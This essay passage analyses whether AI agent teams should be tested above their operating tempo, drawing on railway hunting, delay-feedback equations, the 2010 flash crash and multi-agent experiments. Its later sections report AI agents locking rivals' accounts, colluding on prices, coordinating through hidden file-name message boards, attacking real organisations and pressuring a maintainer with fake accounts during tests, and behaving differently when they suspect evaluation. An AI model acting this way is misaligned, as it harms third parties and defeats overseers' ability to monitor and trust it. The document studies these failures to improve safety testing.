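Operators can load-test their reviewers as well. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests mixing deliberately wrong proposals into the normal flow of requests and blocking them before they take effect, whatever the reviewer decides. The share of these that the reviewer catches, the time per decision and the share of requests refused would together show whether approval is a real check. If it is a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy allows. Repeating the test at 10, 20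 and 40 requests an hour would show how the quality of review changes with tempo, which is missing from the evidence so far.

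## Feedback loops that become unstable when they run faster

In hunting, each correction carries the wheelset past the centre of the track, first to one side and then to the other. Software that corrects errors can swing in the same way if it acts on old information. The original error may have gone by the time a correction takes effect, and the correction then creates a new error in the other direction. Whether these swings die away or grow depends on how much the software corrects before the results are available.

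### A warehouse with late figures

Suppose an AI agent tries to keep 1,000 boxes in a warehouse. It ships boxes out when it sees too many and orders more when it sees too few, but its stock figures are always out of date. Let *x* be the number of boxes above 1,000, so that a shortage counts as negative. The simplest equation for this is

**x′(t) = −k·x(t − τ)**

Here x′(t) is how fast the stock is changing now, and x(t − τ) is the surplus τ hours ago. The constant *k* measures how strongly the agent reacts. If *k* is 0.5 per hour, an agent that sees 100 surplus boxes removes boxes at 50 an hour.

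If the figures were up to date, the surplus would shrink smoothly to zero for any value of *k*. Suppose instead that they are two hours old and the stock is 100 boxes too high when the agent starts. With *k* at 0.5, the agent removes 50 boxes an hour and reaches its target after two hours. But its figures still show a surplus for another two hours, so it keeps removing boxes until it is 50 short. With *k* at 1, it reaches the target after one hour and is 150 short after three.

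| Hours since start | Surplus with *k* = 0.5 per hour | Surplus with *k* = 1 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | −100 |
| 4 | −50 | −100 |
| 6 | −17 | 167 |
| 8 | 21 | 100 |
| 10 | 16 | −260 |
| 12 | −6 | −78 |
| 14 | −10 | 386 |

In the middle column, each full swing is soon about 22 per cent as large as the one before, while in the right-hand column each is about 1.9 times as large.

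A short calculation gives the boundary between the two cases. There the swings keep the same size, so *x* follows a wave, cos ωt, whose rate of change is −ω sin ωt. The right-hand side of the equation is −k cos(ωt − ωτ). As the delay grows from zero, the two sides first match when ωτ = π/2 and ω = k, because a cosine wave delayed by a quarter of a cycle is a sine wave. The loop is therefore stable only while

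**kτ < π/2, or about 1.57.**

The table's two columns show kτ values of 1 and 2. At the stability boundary, one full swing takes four times the delay, or eight hours in this example, and the agent makes its largest correction just as the stock passes its target. To avoid overshooting, the agent has to react much more gently, with kτ no higher than about 0.37.

A wheelset overshoots because of its inertia and weakening creep forces, while the warehouse overshoots because its information arrives late. In both systems, swings die out on one side of a threshold and grow on the other. Like the wheelset's, the warehouse's swings cannot grow forever, because its stock cannot fall below zero or exceed its capacity.

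### What *k* and τ stand for in AI systems

For a group of AI agents, *k* depends on how much of the visible error each action corrects, how many actions each agent takes per hour, and how many agents work on the same error. The delay τ is the time from a change in the shared environment until the response takes effect. It can include data collection, the model's thinking time, a wait for human approval, and software testing.

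In this equation, speeding up the whole loop does not make it unstable, because if every part runs twice as fast, *k* doubles, τ halves and kτ stays the same. The loop can become unstable when the agent speeds up but another part, such as an hourly sales report or a supplier's delivery van, keeps its old pace. The half-pace test can therefore reveal the fault.

Adding agents can also push a loop past the threshold. Suppose each agent corrects a tenth of the visible error per hour, again with a two-hour delay. One agent has a kτ of 0.2 and never overshoots. Seven agents together have a kτ of 1.4 and still settle, but with eight it reaches 1.6 and the swings grow. Testing a single agent would not reveal this, however long the test ran. This calculation assumes that all eight agents see the same figures and react alike, so agents that divide the work would avoid the problem.

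Real agents act in separate steps, which makes the effect of pace easier to see. If an agent has taken *n* actions whose effects are not yet visible, the share of the error that it can correct with each action has to stay below

**2 sin(π / (4n + 2)).**

Suppose that results take five minutes to appear:

| Time between actions | Actions not yet visible | Limit on the correction per action |
|---|---|---|
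| 6 minutes | 0 | 200% |
| 4 minutes | 1 | 100% |
| 2 minutes | 2 | 62% |
| 90 seconds | 3 | 45% |

An agent that corrects half of the error it sees will settle if it acts every two minutes, but its swings will grow if it follows the same rule every 90 seconds.

Loops can also grow out of control without any delay if each round amplifies the one before. When agents respond to each other's outputs and each response is 10 per cent more extreme than the last, the effect doubles about every seven rounds. A slower pace gives people time to notice this growth but does not prevent it. The doubling takes about a week if each round takes a day, but about seven seconds if each round takes a second.

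### The crash of 6 May 2010

Automated trading is the best-documented example of machines reacting to each other faster than people can. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indexes, already down more than 4 per cent that day, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The staffs of the country's two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), released a preliminary report twelve days later. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their full findings to 30 September.

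MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of the official account, which centres on the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program designed to sell 9 per cent of the number traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

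| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls by about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It falls by another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange halts trading in the E-Mini for five seconds |
| 2:51 | The program finishes, while prices are rising fast |

The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold contracts for long. They soon began to sell what they had bought, often to each other. In the 15 seconds before the halt they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. The repeated trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster.

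*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies this link between selling and volume as the source of the crash. A rough calculation shows when the link would make selling accelerate. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *h* times within a minute. A sale of 100 contracts then adds 100*h* to the volume, and the program sells another 9*h* in the next minute. If *h* is 5, the program sells an extra 45 contracts, then about 20, and the effect fades. If *h* is 12, it sells an extra 108, then about 117, and the sales keep growing. At half the trading speed, only 6 of those 12 trades would fall within the program's one-minute window, and the effect would fade. These values of *h* are invented, but they show how faster trading could destabilise a program whose own rule had not changed.

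The company had sold a similar number of contracts before. That time, it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000, or fewer than 250 a minute. On 6 May, it sold 75,000 in about 20 minutes, or some 3,750 a minute. The comparison is crude because speed was not the only difference. The earlier sale used a mixture of manual trading and programs that also took price and time into account, and markets on 6 May were already under stress.

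The official figures are also evidence that the selling program was not the sole cause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or roughly 2,700 a minute. It must then have sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes, well over twice as fast, while prices were rising. The difference was in the number of willing buyers. Just before the halt, orders waiting to buy E-Minis had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. The regulators suggest that ordinary investors could not or would not buy while prices moved so fast.

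### How much did the fast traders matter?

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some people who work in trading doubted the official account, and it suggests that the hot-potato trading may be a misleading explanation. Researchers have proposed other causes, including an imbalance between buy and sell orders, market manipulation and single large orders.

The regulators' figures support arguments on both sides. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the fast traders reduced their holdings by about 2,000 contracts. At its average rate, the selling program would have sold at least four times as many in that time, so the fast traders' net selling can explain only a small part of the fall. But they bought and sold nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, a third of all trading. The selling program reacted to trading volume rather than net sales, so their trading could have made the crash worse.

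*AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* describes the crash as the product of feedback between programs and people. It concludes from the official reports and the academic literature that interactions between algorithms make it hard to isolate any one firm's role. An official study of a similar but smaller event in the US government bond market on 15 October 2014 found no clear single cause.

The crash is evidence that a feedback loop can run too fast for the people who would normally steady it. It was not an oscillation like hunting, because prices fell and recovered only once, although contracts passed back and forth.

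### Price jumps faster than a second

If machines can move prices before people react, there should be many smaller crashes too brief for anyone to see. In 2013 Johnson and colleagues reported 18,520 sudden jumps and falls in American share prices between 2006 and 2011. The falls took less than 650 milliseconds and the jumps less than 950. They argued that markets behave differently at these speeds because machines trade only with each other.

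*Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) tests whether feedback between algorithms is needed to explain the price jumps, although such feedback could dominate on such short timescales. In at least 60 per cent of the events it examines, a single market order (an instruction to buy or sell immediately at the best available price) caused the largest part of the price change.

One large order can move a price without any feedback. If 100 shares are on sale at $10.00, 100 at $10.10 and 100 at $10.20, an order for 300 shares buys them all and instantly moves the price by 2 per cent. It would have the same effect in a market running at half the speed, as long as the same orders were waiting. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* also finds that large market orders are more common in a financial crisis, which would explain why the jumps are more common then.

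The criticism is consistent with feedback in up to 40 per cent of the events. If that share also applied to Johnson's collection, it would cover at most about 7,400 events. A single order doesn't rule out feedback either, since an algorithm may have placed it in response to earlier trades. But the speed of a price jump alone does not show that a loop caused it.

### Trading halts

The five-second halt on 6 May stopped the fast part of the loop while the slower parts kept running. The Institute for Financial Markets (IFM) explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the halt, but the exchange carried out no trades. More people became willing to buy, and the E-Mini stabilised when trading resumed.

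A pause alone does not cure an unstable loop. If the warehouse agent with *k* at 1 stopped for two hours, its figures would catch up with the real stock. But when it restarted, it would react as strongly as before, and a surplus of 100 boxes would again become a shortage of 150. The market recovered because new buyers arrived during the pause. A lasting cure requires changing how strongly the loop reacts or how long the delay is.

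After the crash, the SEC and the exchanges introduced a halt for individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that all American exchanges had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 per cent within the previous five. *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* had called for such "deep breath mechanisms" to give markets time to restore order. A 10 per cent rule would not have stopped the E-Mini's fall, which was just over 5 per cent in the four and a half minutes before its halt. The older market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger that day either.

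Halts can also do harm if only some participants stop. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused automatically when prices moved too far. On 6 May these pauses removed buyers just when sellers needed them, much as a failed yaw damper leaves a bogie free to swing. Some firms switched to trading by hand but could not keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume. A few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. MarketWatch's summary concludes that one firm's withdrawal may do little damage, but the simultaneous withdrawal of many can create a crisis. The five-second halt worked better because it stopped buyers and sellers together.

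### From one language model to many

Research on feedback loops in language models began with single models. In 2024 Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues described an agent that writes social media posts to attract attention. It reads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both attention and toxicity. They argued that tests with a fixed set of questions miss such effects because the model's outputs don't affect its later inputs. Like the goal drift in the simulated investment fund, this effect depends on the number of rounds, not on their pace.

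Later experiments have mostly put several agents into one environment. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one that produced a runaway loop. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second, a rate they chose themselves, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Each agent had a reason to send requests more often when the queue was full, which filled the queue further, much as retries do on an overloaded server. The researchers did not run the same agents with a limit on requests per second, which would have shown whether the loop ran away only above a certain request rate.

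Agents built on the same model also tend to do the same thing at the same time. When 30 of them started work on a computer game together, 18 chose the same name for their copy of the code. This matters for the delay equation because eight agents combine into one strong reaction only if they react alike. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all run on the same model.

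In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing about the others. Each agent's progress undid the work of the other two. Agents locked their rivals' accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs. Most runs with the older models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle within four hours, while 98 per cent of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Slowing the agents down would probably not remove this escalating loop, because their goals would still conflict.

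### Larger teams

Anthropic also had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours. An agent that wanted to change shared code submitted a proposal, called a pull request, for the team to merge into the main version. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposals merged fell steeply as the teams grew. Teams of 80 opened 876 proposals with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6 but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Stale information would produce this result, since each agent works from a copy of code that others are changing. Teams using newer models merged most of their proposals, though with several of these models this was largely because the agents kept to their own files.

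Conflicting changes should become more common as agents make more changes per hour, whether because there are more agents or because each works faster. Adding agents raises one part of the operating tempo, the number running at once. But it also gives each agent more others to communicate with and creates more work to divide, so the result does not show what a faster pace alone would do.

Adding agents does not always increase activity. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports tests in which several users each had their own agent and the agents shared a resource. In one set of tests, 4 to 16 agents drew on a common computing budget. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The average number of active agents therefore went from 2.6 to 1.6 with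 Sonnet 5 and from 3.3 to 4 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Teams four times the size had about as many agents at work, unlike the eight warehouse agents, whose corrections add up.

Teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result on these tasks, compared with 64 per cent when one agent served every user. Larger teams also faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole decline. Letting agents message each other did not reliably help. In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 69.5 per cent of cases with messaging and 81.0 per cent without it.

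One of the remedies gives an agent fresher information, which shortens τ in the delay equation. In a test with shared food orders, the software blocked an agent from placing the order until it had read its messages. Paliskara and colleagues report that this rescued more failed orders than rerunning them did. The test did not produce growing swings, however, so it does not show that the agents had crossed a threshold.

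### A thousand agents on one proof

The largest of these teams, with one lead agent and 999 helpers, had a job with less scope for harmful feedback. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how the team wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours using Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Two months earlier, dozens of agents guided by a researcher had taken 11 days to write the first computer-checked proof of the theorem.

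The new team produced tokens faster than the earlier team overall, but each agent worked more slowly. The team produced about 2 billion tokens in 28.7 hours, or 70 million an hour, three times the earlier team's rate. Its 1,000 agents averaged about 70,000 tokens an hour each. Even if the earlier team had 100 agents, each would have averaged about 230,000. The two projects used different models and tools, and the new team started with 47 of the earlier team's results, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of pace or of the number of agents.

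Martin reports one clear limit. When the agents shared a single machine, it reached capacity at about 100 agents, and more than half of the runs at that size had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Slower agents would have needed less processing power at any moment, but probably almost as much memory and disk space, so this limit depends at least partly on the number of agents rather than their speed. The researchers removed the limit by giving each agent its own virtual machine.

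They also gave the agents a shared database where they could claim tasks and record finished work. In early attempts at the first proof, agents had lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The shared record reduces τ by giving each agent recent information, and claims reduce *k* by stopping many agents from correcting the same gap at once. The checker also helps, because it rejects a wrong step before other agents can build on it. An agent that changes a price or deletes a file usually has no such check.

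Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a smaller project, in which 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents worked on a shared codebase without active human intervention, and the compiler could build the Linux kernel. But without a comparison at another speed or team size, we can't tell from this one success how close the team was to a threshold where it would fail.

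| Experiment | Number of agents | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fantasy game | Varied, 10 to 80 | Fixed at 12 hours |
| Anthropic's conflicting rewrites | Fixed at 3 | Up to 4 hours |
| Paliskara and colleagues' shared budget | Varied, 4 to 16 | Not tested as a cause |
| Martin's proof | About 100 on one machine, then 1,000 on separate ones | 28.7 hours for the final run |
| Carlini's compiler | Fixed at 16 | One project |

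None of these experiments varies pace alone. The real-time game tests did vary pace alone, but they used single agents and measured whether an agent acted in time, not whether several agents destabilised one another.

Such an experiment is now possible. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly, for twice the price. Testers could give the same team the same tasks at both speeds and count how often its changes conflict with or reverse each other.

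Whether the agent stays stable in fast mode would depend on which parts of its environment stay slow. The stable warehouse agent has a *k* of 0.5 and a two-hour delay, and fast mode might raise *k* to 1.25. If the whole delay is the model's own thinking time, it shrinks to 48 minutes, kτ stays at 1 and the stock still settles. If one of the two hours is a wait for stock figures, the delay shrinks only to 84 minutes, kτ rises to 1.75 and the swings grow. A test with instant, simulated stock figures would miss this instability because it leaves out the one-hour wait.

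## Whether the railway precedent carries over to AI testing

The case for testing AI systems above their operating tempo rests on five premises:

1. Some failures of AI systems appear only above a threshold in tempo.
2. Below the threshold they are absent, not just rare.
3. Present evaluations run below the threshold.
4. A test can go past the threshold without causing harm.
5. The result still holds in service.

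Railway engineers can defend all five for hunting, as long as maintenance keeps the wheels within the tested range, but the evidence for AI systems is uneven.

### Whether AI failures have a threshold

Servers and automated correction loops have thresholds, as trains do. A server whose clients retry failed requests can get stuck in overload only above a certain load, and corrections based on late information swing more and more widely only above a certain pace. It is doubtful that language models have such a threshold, because the time between requests does not change how they answer the same text. A faster tempo might therefore destabilize the servers or markets around a model without causing any hunting in the model itself.

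Like an AI agent, a steel wheel has no critical speed of its own, because hunting depends on the whole vehicle and the rail. This doesn't undermine the case for testing agents at operating tempo, but testers have to run them together with the servers, data feeds and reviewers they will depend on, and with the same delays as in operation.

A more serious difficulty is that many documented failures in groups of agents have little to do with speed. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents used file names as a hidden message board, and one of them reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. Slower agents could have read the same board. In a pricing experiment by Anthropic, three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale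 prices. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched each other's public prices to the penny when they had none. This collusion took several rounds, but nothing suggests that the rounds had to be fast.

Anderson concludes that safety in a single agent often does not carry over to a group. That is a good reason to test groups, but it does not show that the tests must run at operating speed. The first premise is well supported for the machinery around AI models. It is plausible but unproved for the agents' own decisions, because none of the team experiments described earlier found a pace at which a stable team became unstable.

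### Absent or only rare

Slow testing cannot find a failure that never occurs at low tempo, but enough of it would eventually find one that is only rare. Language models generate words partly at random, so hardly any action has a probability of exactly zero. A test without failures also cannot prove that the rate is zero. After *n* independent runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95 per cent confidence), which is 5 per cent for sixty runs.

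Randomness does not always blur a threshold much, however. Take the earlier server, which handles 1,000 requests a second and whose clients give up after 2 seconds. It can get stuck only if at least 2,000 requests pile up. If requests arrive at random and processing times follow an exponential distribution, the chance of finding at least *n* requests at a given moment is ρⁿ, where ρ is the load as a share of capacity:

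| Requests per second | Chance that at least 2,000 have piled up |
|---|---|
| 900 | Less than 1 in 10⁹¹ |
| 990 | About 2 in a billion |
| 999 | 13.5% |

Real traffic comes in larger bursts, so the true chances are higher. Even so, cutting the load by 10 per cent can make an everyday event so unlikely that it will practically never happen by chance alone.

The change with speed looks more gradual in language models than in railway vehicles. In the experiment with six video games, Jev's average score fell with each increase in clock speed. But an average can hide sharp thresholds, because a move fails when the model's answer takes longer than the game allows, and that limit varies between games and between moves. To tell whether a failure is absent at slow speeds or only rare, testers should track that one failure in one setting at several speeds. If it occurs in half of the fast runs and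 speed makes no difference, the chance of ten slow runs in a row without it is less than one in a thousand.

### What present tests leave out

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. In August 2026, Anderson found that these cards included almost no tests of several agents together. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 had some basic tests of what groups of agents can do, and the only other example was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

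Outside evaluators also tend to test one agent at a time. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put each model in the role of a research assistant at an AI company to see whether it would sabotage safety research. The main forecasts by Williams and colleagues, based on replayed ChatGPT conversations, exclude traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and from other companies' programs that call the models directly. One would expect the fastest loops in that excluded traffic.

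Testing time is also short. Before Anthropic let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview more widely as an agent, it added a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic acknowledged that it was difficult to test long runs on a network rigorously enough in a short period. This is evidence that tests miss problems, but the cause could be duration or variety rather than tempo.

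Running thousands of copies through a benchmark in parallel does not fill this gap if the copies cannot affect one another. But the copies in a test may be less separate than the testers believe. Anderson reports that during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, copies of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated with copies in other runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other copies had created. The evaluators had meant to test single agents, but they partly tested a group whose size and pace they had not chosen.

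Nobody has located such a threshold, so nobody can say that present tests run below it. But published evaluations rarely vary the pace or let agents affect one another, so they would probably miss the threshold wherever it was.

### Going past the threshold without harm

The engineers at Pueblo deliberately made freight cars hunt and never came close enough to a derailment to end the programme. AI testers have a worse record, even at ordinary tempo. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into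 accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

A faster test would leave a supervisor less time to step in. If 1,000 agents each act every ten seconds and the supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice a problem and stop them, the agents take 3,000 more actions before they stop. At 2.5 times the speed, they take 7,500.

This danger comes mainly from how the testers set up the exercise. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice for such tests but no longer is. The model also ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. OpenAI had likewise switched off its monitoring for the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face. By contrast, the thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had no internet access. Martin describes how each worked in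 its own closed environment, with a single gateway to the shared database and code. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed every action afterwards.

UK AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm no matter how the model behaves. An overspeed test can meet that standard, but it will be less realistic. A closed environment may lack the delays that make a fast loop unstable, such as late sales figures and busy reviewers, so testers have to add them. Testers also need an automatic stop, and they should not rely on clearing the environment between runs. Anderson reports that OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

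### Whether the result lasts

A train's margin shrinks as its wheels wear, but an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not wear, and an operator can run exactly the same ones for years. In that respect, the results of an AI test should stay valid longer than those of a railway test.

However, everything around the weights can change. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the rates often varied more while one model was in service than they changed when the next model replaced it. OpenAI altered the models' standing instructions during that period, so the models may not have caused the variation, but a test result would have gone out of date either way.

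An AI system's operating tempo can also change. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports speeds up to 30 per cent higher than those of the previous versions, even without the optional fast mode. If a company had tested a team of agents on the older version at 10 per cent above its normal tempo, the margin that European railways use, the team could exceed its tested range as soon as the company upgraded.

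A result can also be wrong from the start. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in real use, on long tasks where an agent must decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or other obstacle. All six did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real situations. Making a model look less safe than it is is the less dangerous error if the test only has to give a verdict of safe or unsafe. But if a tester is trying to locate a threshold, an error in either direction puts the service limit in the wrong place.

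Railways deal with such changes by making approval conditional. An AI developer could do the same by recording the model version, its instructions, the number of agents and the delays, and repeating the test when any of them goes outside what was tested. This remedy is weaker for AI because the operator has to guess which of many changes matter, while railway engineers know from their equations that they have to measure conicity.

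### One speed and several tempos

A train has one speed, and Carter's equations show which other quantities affect the threshold. But the operating tempo of a team of agents has three parts: pace, number and delay. Five settings for each give 125 combinations, and testing every combination ten times would take 1,250 runs. If each run took as long as the thousand-agent proof, doing them one after another would take four years.

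A trusted equation would reduce the number of tests needed. In the warehouse example only the product kτ matters, so a tester could vary whichever of k and τ was easier to change. But the equation assumes that the agent follows a fixed rule. Unlike a wheelset, which does not adjust its treads in response to traffic, real agents change their behaviour when conditions change. For example, agents that faced a full job queue flooded it with automatic requests.

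Testing is possible without a theory. Leary's team found the flat car's threshold to within a few miles per hour by raising the speed and watching the sensors, while their computer model misjudged the effect of the trailers. But without a theory, testers can't reliably extrapolate from their results. A result for ten agents at one delay applies only to those conditions, and any claim about forty agents is a guess until forty are tested.

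### Models that recognise tests

Being watched doesn't change how a wagon runs, but it may change how an AI model behaves, because models often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

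A model can consider that it is being tested without acting on the idea. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that 43 per cent of conversations reached this level, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5, and complains that Anthropic hardly estimates the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

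Two experiments give partial answers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that tempted them to cheat and, in some runs, added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a test of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, which peralice chose because it was likely to show an effect. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling agents about an evaluation made no significant difference unless the agents were also told what it was measuring. Correct and incorrect descriptions of what it measured shifted their success rates substantially in opposite directions.

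A model may also use the idea that it is being tested as an excuse for bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated UK AISI's July exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that nothing was real.

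A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters little when an overspeed test looks for faults that do not depend on the model's judgement. A queue, for example, grows at the same rate whatever the agents believe. For faults that do depend on judgement, testers can still compare results at different speeds. If the model suspects a test equally often at both speeds, suspicion alone cannot explain why it fails at only one of them. The comparison does not work if an unusually high speed makes the model suspect a test, or if suspicion makes it behave well at every speed. Testers should therefore record how often the model mentions a test at each speed.

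They can also make the test harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues studied four models, all older than Mythos 5.2, that could not reliably tell test runs from real use. Models suspected a test about as often in the replayed conversations used by Williams and colleagues as in real traffic. Neither method has several agents working against a clock, and a test that did would be harder to disguise.

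### Small models pushed hard

The Derby engineers studied hunting on a one-fifth-scale model before they used full-size wagons. AI research has a comparable case from 2023, although it concerns the training of models.

A language model learns by changing its weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. Teams training large models had reported breakdowns in training that did not occur in smaller models with the same settings. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, caused the same breakdowns in small models by raising the learning rate.

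One of these breakdowns involves attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each earlier word matters to the current one. For each pair of words it calculates a score:

**z = q·k / √d**

Here *q* and *k* are lists of *d* numbers that the model derives from the two words, and q·k is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The weight a word receives is proportional to e^z, so a word that scores 10 points more than another gets about 22,000 times its weight. Doubling all the numbers in both lists quadruples the scores. If the numbers keep growing, one word takes nearly all the weight and training fails. Rescaling *q* and *k* before multiplying them, a known remedy for large models, worked equally well in the small ones.

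Wortsman and colleagues found that every run with a largest score above 10,000 failed. They then plotted that score against model size, fitted a curve, and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) would exceed that limit at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained one and it broke down, with a largest score close to the predicted value. Railway engineers can similarly estimate a critical speed from how quickly swings die away at lower speeds.

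They also describe a different training instability that looks more like hunting. Suppose the loss is ½hx², where *x* is a weight's distance from its best value and *h* is how sharply the loss curves. With a learning rate η, each step multiplies *x* by 1 − ηh. If ηh is 1.9, the weight overshoots but ends 10 per cent closer to its best value, whereas if ηh is 2.1, it ends 10 per cent further away and the swings grow. This limit of 2 is the same as the 200 per cent limit for an agent that sees the result of each correction before it makes the next. In large networks, *h* tends to rise during training until ηh crosses the limit, much as wear raises conicity. The swings then often carry the weights to a region where the loss curves less, and training settles again.

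These training failures don't depend on operating tempo. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, not how quickly the steps happen, so a run on chips twice as fast would take the same steps and fail at the same one. After release, an operator normally doesn't change the weights, so there are no training steps that could fail. Only the test method carries over from railways, which is to reproduce a large system's fault by pushing a small system harder.

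For agents, that might mean using ten fast ones to stand in for eighty at normal speed. The delay equation allows this swap because *k* depends on the number of agents multiplied by their pace, but the swap may not work for real teams. When Paliskara and colleagues enlarged a team from four agents to sixteen, the number that did any work stayed about the same, so a small, fast team would have overstated how active the large one was. A small, fast team would be useful for a first test because it needs fewer agents, but it would not replace testing the full team.

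### A test plan for a team of software agents

Suppose a company wants a team of agents to take on up to 20 programming tasks an hour in a shared codebase. The numbers in this example are invented. An agent copies the code, makes a change, waits for the automatic tests and merges the change half an hour after it started. Each change that other agents merge in that half-hour has a 2 per cent chance of clashing with the agent's change. Every clash requires a repair, which is another change that can clash.

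If the team merges *r* changes an hour, each change overlaps with r/2 others and causes r/100 repairs on average. With *n* new tasks an hour, the work is steady when

**r = n + r²/100, which gives r = 50 ± 10√(25 − n).**

The smaller answer is the rate at which the team normally works. The larger one is a tipping point, above which repairs create further repairs faster than they die out. Suppose also that the team can merge at most 80 changes an hour:

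| New tasks per hour | Normal merges per hour | Surge that starts a runaway |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | None possible |
| 16 | 20 | 80 an hour |
| 21 | 30 | Over 70 an hour |
| 24 | 40 | Over 60 an hour |
| 26 | No steady rate | Any |

A team that has run away merges 80 changes an hour, which create 64 repairs and leave room for only 16 new tasks. It cannot recover while new tasks arrive at more than 16 an hour, although an undisturbed team works steadily at up to 25. Single clashes happen at every pace, but a runaway cannot last below 16. The testers don't know these numbers and have to find them.

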